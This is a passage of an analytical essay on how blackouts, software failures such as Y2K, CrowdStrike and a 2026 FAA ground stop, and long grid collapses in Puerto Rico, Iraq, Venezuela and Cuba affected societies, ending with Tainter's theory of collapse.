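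The looting of 1977 is evidence against any general claim that blackouts bring out solidarity, but it doesn't contradict the claim about panic, because people who pick out televisions and furniture aren't fleeing. Corwin and Miles argue that an outage can suspend the norms that protect property, and that police are helpless without at least tacit public support. They describe the groups that form to help victims, which disaster researchers call the "emergency social system", as a community's attempt to restore its rules.

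Some of the evidence for solidarity is also weaker than it seems. The fond accounts of the 1965 blackout come partly from recollections that a history centre gathered later, and people who had a frightening or dull night may be less keen to share their memories. But the evidence that crime fell that night does not depend on anyone's memory.

A bigger problem is that these people had good reason to expect the power to come back. Nye writes that the solidarity of recent blackouts rests on "the implicit belief that the power will soon return". People also had supplies. Water was only a slight problem in 1977 because most apartment buildings had roof tanks that held enough for 24 to 48 hours, and the power came back after 25 hours. Outside help was also close, with some 250 state police on duty in New York on the second night. In 2025 Spain deployed 30,000 police officers to keep order, according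 to Offshore Technology (2025), so the public's good nature was not the only thing keeping the streets calm.

Wartime bombing lasted much longer than the blackouts, but the bombed countries had more electricity, so we can learn little about living without power from their citizens' composure.

This also weakens the inference that social conditions matter more than the technical fault. The fault largely determines how long the power stays off, and in New York that varied only from about half a day to a little over a day, so comparing the three blackouts can't show that length is unimportant. In a more recent survey by the NYC Health Department, 58 per cent of New Yorkers had a working flashlight and three days of food and water. None of the three blackouts lasted long enough to outlast those supplies, but a four-day blackout would outlast even them.

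## Was Y2K a disaster prevented or a false alarm, and what have later software failures shown?

A blackout can't spread beyond its grid, but the same program can run in every country. Before 2000, many engineers feared that the Y2K bug would cause a common-mode failure, stopping computers everywhere on the same night. That didn't happen, and people still disagree about why.

### The two-digit year

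When computer memory was expensive, programmers saved space by storing 1975 as 75. This works as long as every date in a calculation falls in the same century. In 1999, a program that subtracts the year of birth from the current year gives the right age for someone born in 1960:

99 − 60 = 39

In 2000 the same program gives

00 − 60 = −60

Interest calculations go wrong in the same way. £1,000 deposited in 1995 at 5 per cent simple interest had earned £250 by 2000, but a program that stored years as two digits would calculate the interest as £1,000 × 0.05 × (00 − 95) = −£4,750.

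If the program stops when it reaches a negative age, staff at least know that something is wrong. If it ignores the minus sign, it treats a 40-year-old as a 60-year-old, and the error may go unnoticed for months.

Programmers could fix the fault by storing all four digits of the year. A cheaper fix, called "windowing", was to choose a cut-off and read any two-digit year below it as a year in the 2000s. With a cut-off of 30, the program reads 00 as 2000 and 60 as 1960. Windowing only postpones the fault, in this case until 2030.

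Embedded chips, the small processors built into pumps, valves, lifts, medical devices and power station controls, caused the most worry. A bank could find and correct the dates in its own programs, but the program in a valve's chip was usually fixed at the factory, and the valve's owner often did not know whether it used a date. There were billions of such chips, too many to test. They also controlled physical equipment. A bank can correct a wrong interest payment a week later, but if the controls of many power stations fail at midnight, the grid may fail within seconds.

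Most of these chips turned out not to use the calendar date. A pump controller, for example, counts the seconds since the pump started, so the year does not affect it.

### What people feared and what they spent

Some forecasters warned of collapse. In *Time Bomb 2000* (1998), the software engineer Edward Yourdon and his daughter Jennifer asked readers to consider losing services for a few days, a month, a year or ten years. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70 per cent. American and Russian officers monitored missile-warning data together in Colorado over the new year so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for an attack.

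The research firm Gartner forecast in the 1990s that Y2K repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. IDC, another research firm, later estimated that the world had spent about $308 billion, $134 billion of it in the United States. The familiar figure of about $100 billion comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce and covers only the United States. All these figures are rough, partly because many companies counted the cost of replacing old computers as Y2K work, even though they would soon have replaced them anyway.

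### What failed

The first Y2K failures came years before 2000, in programs that handled future dates. In 1997 a Michigan grocer, Produce Palace, sued over tills that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. On 28 December 1999 about 10,000 card machines that HSBC supplied to British shops stopped working because they checked dates a few days ahead. Shopkeepers used paper slips until the new year.

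Little went wrong on the night of the date change. In Japan, an alarm sounded at the Onagawa nuclear plant shortly after midnight, and radiation-monitoring equipment failed in Ishikawa prefecture, but neither caused any danger. The Pentagon could not process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours. The U.S. Naval Observatory, which keeps the country's official time, showed the year on its website as 19100.

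The most harmful known failure was in Sheffield, England. A hospital laboratory used a program that calculated a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, partly from her age. From January 2000 the program got the ages wrong, and staff didn't find the fault until May. By then the laboratory had sent wrong results to 154 women. Four babies with Down's syndrome were born to mothers who had been told their risk was low.

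Faults kept appearing until the end of 2000. On 31 December some of Norway's newest trains would not start, and engineers got them moving by setting the trains' clocks back a month.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The U.S. Senate's special committee on Y2K thought a disaster had been prevented, and called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on Y2K repairs at the consultancy Deloitte, has likewise argued in the Guardian that the new year was quiet because engineers had spent years finding and correcting faults, many of them serious. The Sheffield case supports his argument to some extent, because it shows what happened when a faulty program was missed.

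The Australian economist John Quiggin disagrees. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), he argues that if the repairs had prevented a disaster, people who made few repairs should have suffered one. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent little, but they had no more trouble than the United States or Australia. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses did nothing about Y2K, but on the first working day of 2000 the Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. Many American schools hadn't finished their repairs either.

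Many governments and companies began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new date months before January 2000. Few had serious trouble, even where repairs were unfinished. Quiggin concludes that most organisations could have followed a policy of "fix on failure", repairing the important systems in advance and the rest only if they broke.

He attributes the overspending to incentives. Managers risked little by paying for unnecessary repairs, because everyone else was doing the same, but those who refused could expect to be sued and fired if their systems then failed. Consultants who sold the repairs had no reason to play down the danger.

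Defenders of the repairs reply that the late starters benefited from other people's work. Much of the world ran software from the same few companies, such as Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, so an Italian firm that bought the latest version of Oracle's software got the repairs made for everyone. Late starters could also learn from earlier tests which equipment needed no attention. Countries such as Russia depended less on computers, so staff could more easily work around a fault.

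This reply fits some cases better than others. Shared software explains a lot about small firms, most of which used standard programs, but less about organisations that ran their own old programs. Lower dependence on computers is a plausible explanation for Russia but much less so for Italy or South Korea.

The comparison is also limited because the organisations that did least to prepare were often those with the least to lose. A shopkeeper with one computer could wait and see, but no large bank left tens of millions of lines of old code unrepaired. Neither side can therefore use small firms' experience to show how an unprepared large bank would have fared.

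How well fixing on failure works also depends on how many others are doing it. Suppose 1,000 programmers are free for emergency repairs and each fault takes one of them two days. If 500 faults appear, they can all be fixed in two days, but 50,000 would take 100 days. A small firm that waited could expect to find a programmer in January because the banks had finished their repairs in December. If the banks had waited too, restoring the firm's systems could have taken months.

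Even with far fewer repairs, Y2K would very probably not have caused long blackouts, let alone a collapse. Embedded chips that nobody had tested kept working almost everywhere, and power stayed on in countries that had done little to prepare. We still don't know whether banks, tax offices and hospitals would have had months of expensive confusion, and I can see no evidence from 2000 that could settle it. Pinker uses Y2K as his model of a false alarm, but that description fits the forecasts of collapse much better than it fits the repair work.

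### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024 computers around the world had a common-mode failure of the kind people had feared in 2000. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect everything the computer does. When a program in the kernel makes a serious error, Windows shuts down the whole machine to avoid corrupting data.

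CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to the company's root cause analysis, one type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never looked for it. The file that CrowdStrike sent at 04:09 UTC that morning required a particular value. Falcon tried to read a 21st item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

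CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by then. This was less than one per cent of the total, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million.

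Withdrawing the file did little for machines that already had it. Each time one restarted, it loaded Falcon, read the file and crashed again, usually before it could download a correction. A technician then had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which also required a 48-digit recovery key if the disk was encrypted. At 15 minutes a machine, a company with 10,000 crashed computers would need 2,500 hours of work, or 50 hours without a break for 50 technicians. CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 25 July, six days after the crash.

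CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a few thousand machines first. Instead, it sent the file to everyone at once, because a description of a new attack is most useful when it arrives quickly. The company has since begun releasing such files in stages.

### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped departures at every American airport. The trouble began at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a contractor was installing a router.

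The contractor, L3Harris, runs the FAA's telecommunications network and was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals that then spread across the network.

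The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Older equipment could not handle the load, and radar and radio data became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and at several facilities that handle planes near airports.

This began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. The FAA ordered the stop at 3:54 pm and lifted it at 8:15 pm, according to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*. The FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, describes the order as a precaution. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. Over three days the total passed 18,000, with more than 1.5 million passengers affected, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over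 logs from November ground stop issue*.

The failure was partly a cascade, with the flood travelling from router to router, but it reached so many centres because they relied on the same kind of ageing router. CBS News' *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop* cites government sources who said the trouble was confined to Cisco models made between 2001 and 2006. Backup lines didn't always help, because controllers at times had intermittent signals on their primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

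The companies and officials disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that the new router was sound and that L3Harris had configured it badly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the router, also says it worked as the installer had configured it. Bedford's account is preliminary, and Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

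Whoever is right, the earlier installations gave little warning, since technicians had installed the same device at least 68 times without trouble. Duffy told the senators that his department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on air traffic, which is why it was done on a busy Friday afternoon (KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). The national failure apparently required a hidden line fault, a forced installation and old routers elsewhere, and installations under other conditions could not have revealed that.

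### Suspicions of AI and a cyberattack

Many people suspected a cause other than a router. The FAA had recently introduced SMART, an AI tool that gives controllers recommendations. When reporters asked that afternoon whether SMART could have contributed, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he couldn't rule anything out (Republic World's *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Across US Airports After Communication Outage*). By that night, he said he had "zero evidence" of a cyberattack or a rogue AI system, though investigators had not yet excluded either (The Korea Times' *US to resume flights after air traffic network failure sparks chaos* (2026)).

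Duffy did rule out SMART that evening. According to AVweb's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, he explained that the tool has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main systems controllers use to track aircraft. Two days later the FAA reported no evidence of a cyberattack, and at the December hearings Bedford and Duffy both attributed the failure to the installation.

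The timing of the ground stop raised suspicion because a Microsoft outage had taken Outlook and other programs offline for most of the previous day. Mullin had to deny a connection, according to The Signal's *FAA lifts emergency ground stop* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, describes the ground stop as part of a wave of unrelated computer outages that frightened Americans. People had also feared a cyberattack when an FAA system failed in January 2023. Contract workers had caused that failure by deleting important files, according to WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

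### Why these failures stayed small

All of these were disruptions, the lowest level on the scale of harm, but they stayed there for different reasons.

Y2K came with decades of warning and an exact date, and the U.S. Social Security Administration began its repairs in 1989. CrowdStrike's customers had no warning. The FAA had a possible warning in the failed installation of 21 October. It had an older one in a router failure in November 2009, after which it introduced safeguards for network changes. Bedford told the House subcommittee that he didn't think those safeguards had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

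Manual fallbacks mattered more when there was little warning. After the CrowdStrike crash, airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand and hospitals went back to paper records. This was slow, but it kept the most urgent work going during the days it took to repair the systems.

Air traffic control has much less time to spare. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA ordered the ground stop, each with only a few hours of fuel. Technicians took hours to find the faulty router, and controllers could not have waited that long. They landed the aircraft safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds never failed, and because the ground stop kept more planes from taking off, much as load shedding reduces demand on a power grid.

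Separate systems also limited the damage. The CrowdStrike file did not affect Apple or Linux computers, and China had little trouble because few organisations there use CrowdStrike. Airlines that used other security software kept flying. L3Harris stabilised the FAA's network by blocking all traffic from El Dorado and from a second site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then turned off the new routers and went back to 25-year-old Cisco ones, according to Business Standard's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026).

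A fallback doesn't help if the same fault disables it. Some companies hit by the CrowdStrike crash had stored their recovery keys on servers that also crashed, so technicians had to restore those servers before they could unlock other machines.

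## What happens when the power stays off for months or years?

The blackouts and software failures described so far ended within days, before most people had used up their supplies. A few places have gone without reliable electricity for much longer. A hurricane wrecked Puerto Rico's grid, bombers wrecked Iraq's, and the grids in Venezuela and Cuba decayed over many years. None of these outages has brought down a government, although Cuba's is still going on.

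### Puerto Rico, 2017 to 2018

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had damaged the island. Maria knocked out the whole grid, and crews needed about eleven months to reconnect the last customers. Almost a third of the island still had no power after three months, according to Weather Underground (2018).

The government at first counted 64 deaths. Two teams of researchers then estimated the excess deaths by different methods and got quite different answers.

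Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, reported a survey led from Harvard. Interviewers asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had lived there and who had died in 2017. Of the 9,522 people in the sample, 18 died before the storm and 38 died in the 102 days between the storm and the end of the year. The yearly death rate after the storm was therefore

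38 ÷ (9,504 × 102/365) ≈ 0.0143

or 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people. This was 62 per cent above the official rate for the same months of 2016, which implies 4,645 excess deaths on the whole island.

The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the survey recorded only 38 deaths. Chance alone could change such a count by about 12 either way (1.96 × √38). Each death in the sample represented about 320 on the island, so the estimate could be nearly 3,900 too high or too low. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left in the household to report their deaths. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

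In *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) at George Washington University used the island's death register, which avoids the problem of a small sample. They compared the deaths registered from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number they expected from earlier years. They estimated 1,191 excess deaths if the population had followed the census estimates, and 2,975, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290, if they allowed for the many people who had left. The second estimate is higher because a smaller population should have had fewer deaths, so more of the registered deaths count as excess.

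That narrow interval covers chance variation but not uncertainty about how many people had left or how old they were. Young emigrants affect the estimate less, because few of them would have died anyway. In the Harvard sample, people who left and did not return had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died.

Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, provide a simpler check. They counted 18,510 death certificates from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018, 1,650 more than a year earlier. By their figures, the population also fell by about 3 per cent. At the previous year's death rate, the smaller population would have had about 16,300 deaths, so the excess was roughly 2,200. They also cite a review that estimated 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths. The true number is probably between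 2,000 and 3,500, which is well inside the Harvard interval.

### How many died because the power was off?

Wind and floods killed some of these people within hours, but the death rate stayed high until the end of December. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found a higher risk of death until February in the poorest municipalities and among older men. The conditions the storm left behind must therefore have caused most of the excess deaths.

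Relatives in the Harvard survey attributed nearly one death in ten directly to the hurricane and about a third to delayed or interrupted medical care. That third is nearly as large as the whole excess, because a 62 per cent rise means that about 38 per cent of the deaths after the storm were extra (0.62 ÷ 1.62). But the survey recorded only 38 deaths after the storm, so a third is about 13. The researchers also could not check the relatives' accounts, and some of those patients would have died anyway.

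Lack of electricity explains part of the lost care. In the survey, 9.5 per cent of households had trouble with breathing equipment that runs on electricity, and 14.4 per cent could not get medicines. Cowan and colleagues found that sepsis deaths rose from 409 to 566 and that deaths from heart disease and diabetes also rose, while cancer deaths fell slightly. This pattern suggests interrupted treatment more than injury, though blocked roads and absent doctors can interrupt treatment just as power cuts can.

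However, Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate, even though remote areas went without power for longest. Their sample included so few deaths that they could easily have missed a link. GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months* reports that the George Washington team called for more research into how the hurricane was involved in the deaths. So the outage very probably killed many hundreds of people, but nobody has separated the deaths it caused from those caused by the storm.

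The hurricane caused about $90 billion in damage. The U.S. Census Bureau estimated that the island lost about 130,000 people, or 4 per cent of its population, in the year to July 2018. The government kept working throughout. Governor Ricardo Rosselló resigned in August 2019, after mass protests over leaked messages and corruption.

### Iraq, 1991

In January and February 1991 an American-led coalition bombed most of Iraq's large power stations during the war to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. By the end of the war, Iraq was generating only a few per cent of its earlier output. The loss of power harmed people mainly through the water:

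1. Pumps and treatment plants stopped. As the pressure in the pipes fell, dirty water could leak in.
2. Sewage pumps stopped too, so sewage backed up into streets and flowed untreated into the rivers.
3. People whose taps had run dry drank from those rivers, and diarrhoea, typhoid and cholera spread.
4. Hospitals that lacked power, clean water and medicines could not treat the sick properly. Small children were in most danger, because diarrhoea dehydrates them quickly.

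A United Nations trade embargo, in force since August 1990, held up spare parts and chlorine, which made each of these problems harder to fix. Martti Ahtisaari, who led a UN mission to Iraq in March 1991, called the war's effects on the country's infrastructure "near-apocalyptic".

For *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (1992), Ascherio and colleagues surveyed 271 clusters of households across Iraq in August and September 1991. Interviewers asked mothers about births and deaths since 1985. The sample covered 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died. After the war began, children under five died at 3.2 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7). Ascherio and colleagues estimated that there were more than 46,900 excess deaths among children between January and August 1991.

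The study is good evidence of a large rise in child deaths, but it does not show how much of it came from the loss of electricity. Bombing, the embargo, failed uprisings in the north and south, and mass flight all happened in the same eight months. Mothers may also have forgotten some deaths from the 1980s, which would make the rise look larger than it was.

The differences between regions suggest that violence and flight contributed heavily to child deaths. Child mortality rose to 5.3 times its earlier level in the north, where Kurdish families fled into the mountains in cold weather, but only to 1.7 times in Baghdad. If failed pumps had been the main cause of death everywhere, a large city that depended on them should have had a bigger rise. But Baghdad's services may have been repaired first. Its 70 per cent rise is perhaps the better guide to the effect of losing services, though the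 embargo also contributed to it.

The demographer Beth Daponte (1993), in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, estimated that the war's after-effects on health killed about 111,000 people of all ages. More than a million people fled towards Iran and Turkey that spring, mostly to escape the army. By most estimates, the economy shrank by more than half.

Saddam Hussein's government came closer to falling than any of the others in this section. In March 1991 rebels took most of Iraq's provinces. The army had just lost a war, which explains the timing of the uprisings better than the blackout does. The government retook everything except part of the Kurdish north within weeks and stayed in power until the American invasion of 2003.

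### Venezuela, March 2019

On 7 March 2019 a fault on the lines from the Guri dam, which supplied most of Venezuela's electricity, blacked out most of the country. Many areas had no power for several days, and further large blackouts followed later that month. Doctors' groups reported a few dozen deaths in hospitals, but there is no reliable estimate of excess deaths. Crowds looted hundreds of shops in Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city. Private economists estimated the national loss at around $1 billion.

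The government blamed an American cyberattack without publishing evidence. Independent engineers pointed to a bush fire under lines that the state utility had failed to keep clear, much as FirstEnergy had failed to cut back its trees in 2003. Oil and gas power stations should have covered part of the loss, but most of them had fallen out of use.

Before the blackout, more than 3 million people had left Venezuela and the economy had shrunk by about half since 2013. President Nicolás Maduro stayed in office for almost seven years after the blackout, until American forces captured him in January 2026.

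### How often has Cuba's grid collapsed?

Cuba's national grid has collapsed repeatedly since October 2024, though press reports differ on how often. After the collapse of 18 September 2026, CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) counted at least six that year, and Infobae's *Cuba sufre un nuevo apagón nacional* (2026) counted seven. La Unión Digital's *Cuba sufrió su octavo apagón nacional en lo que va del año* (2026) gives eight in its headline but seven in its text.

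The best-supported count of Cuba's grid collapses in 2026 is eight. El Financiero's *Esto ya no le gusta a Yuri* (2026) lists them by month: two in March, three in July, two in August and one in September. Earlier reports fit this list. 14ymedio's *Colapsa el sistema eléctrico* (2026) describes the collapse of 14 July as the fifth of the year and the tenth in under two years. Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026) calls it the eleventh since 2022, because it includes the collapse after Hurricane Ian in September 2022. So there were five collapses in late 2024 and 2025, which brings the total from late 2024 to September 2026 to thirteen.

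In early December, América TeVé's *Díaz-Canel promete desarrollo, empleo y “justicia social”* (2026) reported nine collapses for the year, without dates. 14ymedio's *Nueva desconexión parcial del sistema eléctrico nacional deja a Pinar del Río* had reported eight as of 27 October, and more than six partial collapses. The ninth may have happened after that date, or the count of nine may include a partial collapse, such as the one on 4 March that cut off more than half the country.

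### Living with a permanent shortage

Engineers bring the Cuban grid back fairly quickly. They reconnected all of it within two days of the 10 July collapse, according to *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout* (Torres, 2026). In September they reconnected more than half of the country in less than 24 hours, according to *Más de la mitad de Cuba ya está conectada al sistema eléctrico* (ABC Color, 2026).

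But even when the grid is working, Cuba generates too little power to meet demand. On 30 November the state utility, Unión Eléctrica, had to cut off customers throughout the day, shedding up to 1,821 MW of demand, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026). It expected to have 1,058 MW available the next evening against a demand of 2,780 MW. The worst forecast came on 16 October after a fire at a power station, when the utility planned to cut off 75.5 per cent of the country at the peak, according to Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026).

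The utility rotates the cuts, but some districts still go days without power. In late October, parts of the island had none for 70 to 89 hours, according to Infobae's *Cuba se queda a oscuras* (2026). In the eastern province of Granma, some circuits had been off for more than 60 hours by 12 November, and the local utility could then promise at most two hours of power at a time (Infobae's *Una avería en la línea de 110 kilovoltios deja sin electricidad* (2026)).

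Even two hours of power makes a large difference to reserve time. A household that stores three days of water can manage for months on two hours of power every 60 hours, as long as the water pumps run then and fill the tank. With no power at all, it would run out of water on the fourth day. People have also found substitutes for grid power. A private company in Matanzas uses solar panels to charge phones for 100 pesos and electric scooters for up to 500 pesos (about half a US dollar), according to Infobae's *El precio por cargar una motorina con energía solar en Cuba* (2026).

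These substitutes don't cover everything. In the town of Caibarién, telephone and internet service starts around midday and stops at about 10 pm, so nobody can call an ambulance at night (Martí Noticias' *Paneles solares en Cuba no resuelven los apagones*). In March the government said it had postponed surgery for tens of thousands of patients because of the crisis (To Vima's *Γενικό μπλακ άουτ στη Κούβα*, 2026).

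Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the excess deaths. Official infant mortality rose from 4.0 per 1,000 births in 2018 to 7.1 in 2023, but that was before the first of the recent total collapses. Emigration also started before them. The official population fell from about 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to 10.1 million two years later, and the Spanish news agency EFE now gives 9.4 million. Long power cuts were already common in 2022 and may have persuaded some people to leave.

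Protests have been frequent in Cuba, with 766 documented by the human rights group Cubalex in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae. *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo*, published by elDiarioAR, describes a group of women who went to the local Communist Party office after more than 72 hours without power. The authorities switched their supply back on for a few hours. Protesters risk prison, and the courts have tried more than 1,200 people for opposing the government since the mass protests of July 2021. President Miguel Díaz-Canel was still in office on 2 December 2026, when he opened a conference on energy in Havana.

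### The four cases compared

| | Length | Deaths | Migration | Economic loss | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Up to 11 months | About 2,000 to 3,500, from storm and outage together | Net loss of about 130,000 people in a year | About $90 billion in damage | Kept working |
| Iraq, 1991 | Months, then partial supply | About 47,000 young children, from all effects of war and embargo | More than a million fled, mostly from the army | Output fell by more than half | Lost most provinces for a few weeks; survived until 2003 |
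| Venezuela, March 2019 | About a week, then repeated blackouts | A few dozen reported | More than 3 million had already left | About $1 billion | In office until January 2026 |
| Cuba, 2024–26 | More than two years of shortage | No estimate | Population fell from 11.1 million in 2021 to 9.4 million | Output forecast to fall 10.3 per cent in 2026 | Still in office |

Puerto Rico and Iraq were disasters on the scale of harm, and Iraq was close to state failure for a few weeks. The Venezuelan blackout stays at the lowest level if the reported deaths are anywhere near complete, but the experience of New York and Puerto Rico gives some reason to doubt that they are.

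Cuba's crisis is better described as a prolonged disaster than as state failure, because the government still runs the police, courts and hospitals, and controls the whole country. But much of the island has daily power cuts of more than 20 hours, so on electricity alone Cuba arguably meets the test for state failure. It is closer to state failure than any country was during the great blackouts.

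### Which failed first, the grid or the state?

In Cuba, the economy and public administration decayed before the grid began to collapse. Most of the country's large power stations date from the 1960s and 1970s. For years the government put its money into hotels, many of them nearly empty, and in 2023 electricity, gas and water received only about 11 per cent of investment. That share reached 37 per cent in 2025, according to elDiarioAR, but by then the grid was already failing.

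The United States has restricted oil deliveries to Cuba since January 2026, and Venezuelan shipments stopped after Maduro's capture. Cuba needs a little over 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about 40,000, according to El Financiero. By mid-September it had received one major Russian shipment of about 100,000 tonnes since the restrictions began, according to Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026). That is roughly 730,000 barrels, enough to cover a shortfall of 60,000 barrels a day for 12 days. The blockade is not complete. American companies exported 343,000 barrels of fuel to Cuba in September, but this was less than a fifth of that month's shortfall.

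The Cuban and US governments blame each other for the crisis, and the dates support part of each account. Five total collapses happened before the blockade began, so it can't have caused the underlying weakness. But those five took place over about 15 months, and the next eight came in less than nine months. Further decay might have raised the number anyway, but the loss of so much fuel very probably explains much of the increase.

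A failing grid can also speed up its own decay. Suppose wear disables 240 MW of a country's power plant each year, and the economy can pay to repair 10 MW for every 100 MW running. With 3,000 MW running, the country can repair 300 MW a year, which is enough to keep up. With 2,000 MW running, it can repair only 200 MW, so it loses 40 MW in the first year, 44 MW in the second, and more each year after that. Foreign aid that repaired another 50 MW a year would stop the decline.

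Real grids are more complicated, but several of the links are visible. Factories without power earn less foreign currency for fuel and parts, and skilled workers emigrate. People also steal from the grid. A former engineer told Martí Noticias, an outlet funded by the US government, that a substation in the town of Cantel had been out of service since July because its transformer broke after thieves took the insulating oil.

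In Venezuela, too, economic collapse and mass emigration came before the great blackout. In Puerto Rico, the power company had filed for bankruptcy two months before the hurricane, and years of poor maintenance had left its lines weak. Iraq is the exception, because bombing destroyed a working grid.

This makes it misleading to ask whether a society's trouble is technical or political, as people arguing about collapse tend to do. A historian could reasonably attribute Cuba's crisis to bad government, foreign pressure or infrastructure failure, but each explanation would leave out part of the process.

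### What recovery needed

Restoring power first required skilled people. Iraqi engineers restored a useful part of the country's supply within months, under an embargo, because they knew their power stations and could improvise. Many experienced staff at Venezuela's utility had emigrated, leaving fewer people who could do the same.

They also needed parts and materials, some as ordinary as oil. The Iraqis took components from wrecked stations to repair others. Cuba's transformer factory stopped work because it had no insulating oil, and started again when a delivery arrived, according to Tele Pinar's *La Unión Eléctrica reanuda la producción de transformadores*. In early November a plant at Varadero was due to shut down because it lacked lubricating oil, removing 47 MW (Infobae's *Cuba inicia noviembre con una previsión de apagones de hasta 1,922 megavatios* (2026)).

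Outside help mattered most in Puerto Rico, where the US Army Corps of Engineers and crews from mainland utilities rebuilt much of the network. Cuba has received less, but China has helped it expand solar power from about 3 per cent of its electricity in late 2024 to about 10 per cent in 2026, according to Excélsior's *Cuba a oscuras, se registra tercer apagón total en seis meses*. Solar panels shorten the power cuts but don't end them, because they produce nothing in the evening, when Cubans use the most power.

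Finally, some authority had to decide which lines to repair first, pay the crews and protect them. Poor decisions could waste even generous help. Puerto Rico's power company gave a $300 million contract to a tiny firm from Montana instead of asking other utilities for crews. It didn't cancel the contract until the end of October, more than five weeks after the storm.

These four conditions can partly replace one another. Iraq had very little outside help in 1991, but it had engineers, wrecked plants to strip for parts and a government that could direct the work. Four cases can't show how far one condition can make up for another, especially as each country still had a functioning authority and neighbours with electricity, where people could go or get help.

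## How have societies in fact collapsed?

Puerto Rico, Iraq, Venezuela and Cuba all kept a government through their long outages. Many earlier societies lost theirs, usually for political or cultural reasons, according to the second premise of the argument.

Four theories dominate the modern debate. In each, a different weakness builds up inside a society over generations.

### Tainter and the cost of complexity

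Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add soldiers, officials, roads and rules, all of which require resources. Early additions bring large benefits for the resources they use because people tend to start with the least demanding solutions, but later additions bring less and less.

Suppose each new legion costs an empire 10 units of tax a year. The first protects land that yields 30 units, the second 18, the third 11 and the fourth 6. The first three leave the treasury 29 units better off, but the fourth loses 4. If enemies across the border then grow stronger, the emperor may need a fifth legion just to hold the land he already has, which adds 10 units of costs and no income. The empire then has a smaller surplus for a bad year, and its taxpayers get less for their money. A shock that it would once have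 survived can now break it up.

Rome is Tainter's best-known case. Plunder at first paid for its conquests, but once the empire stopped growing, emperors had to meet their costs from each year's harvest. In emergencies they put less silver in each coin. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and about half silver under Septimius Severus, around AD 200. By about 270 the main silver coin was less than 5 per cent silver. Halving the silver lets a mint strike twice as many coins, but the gain disappears once sellers raise their prices to match, and the next emergency requires another cut. A measure of wheat that sold for half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301.

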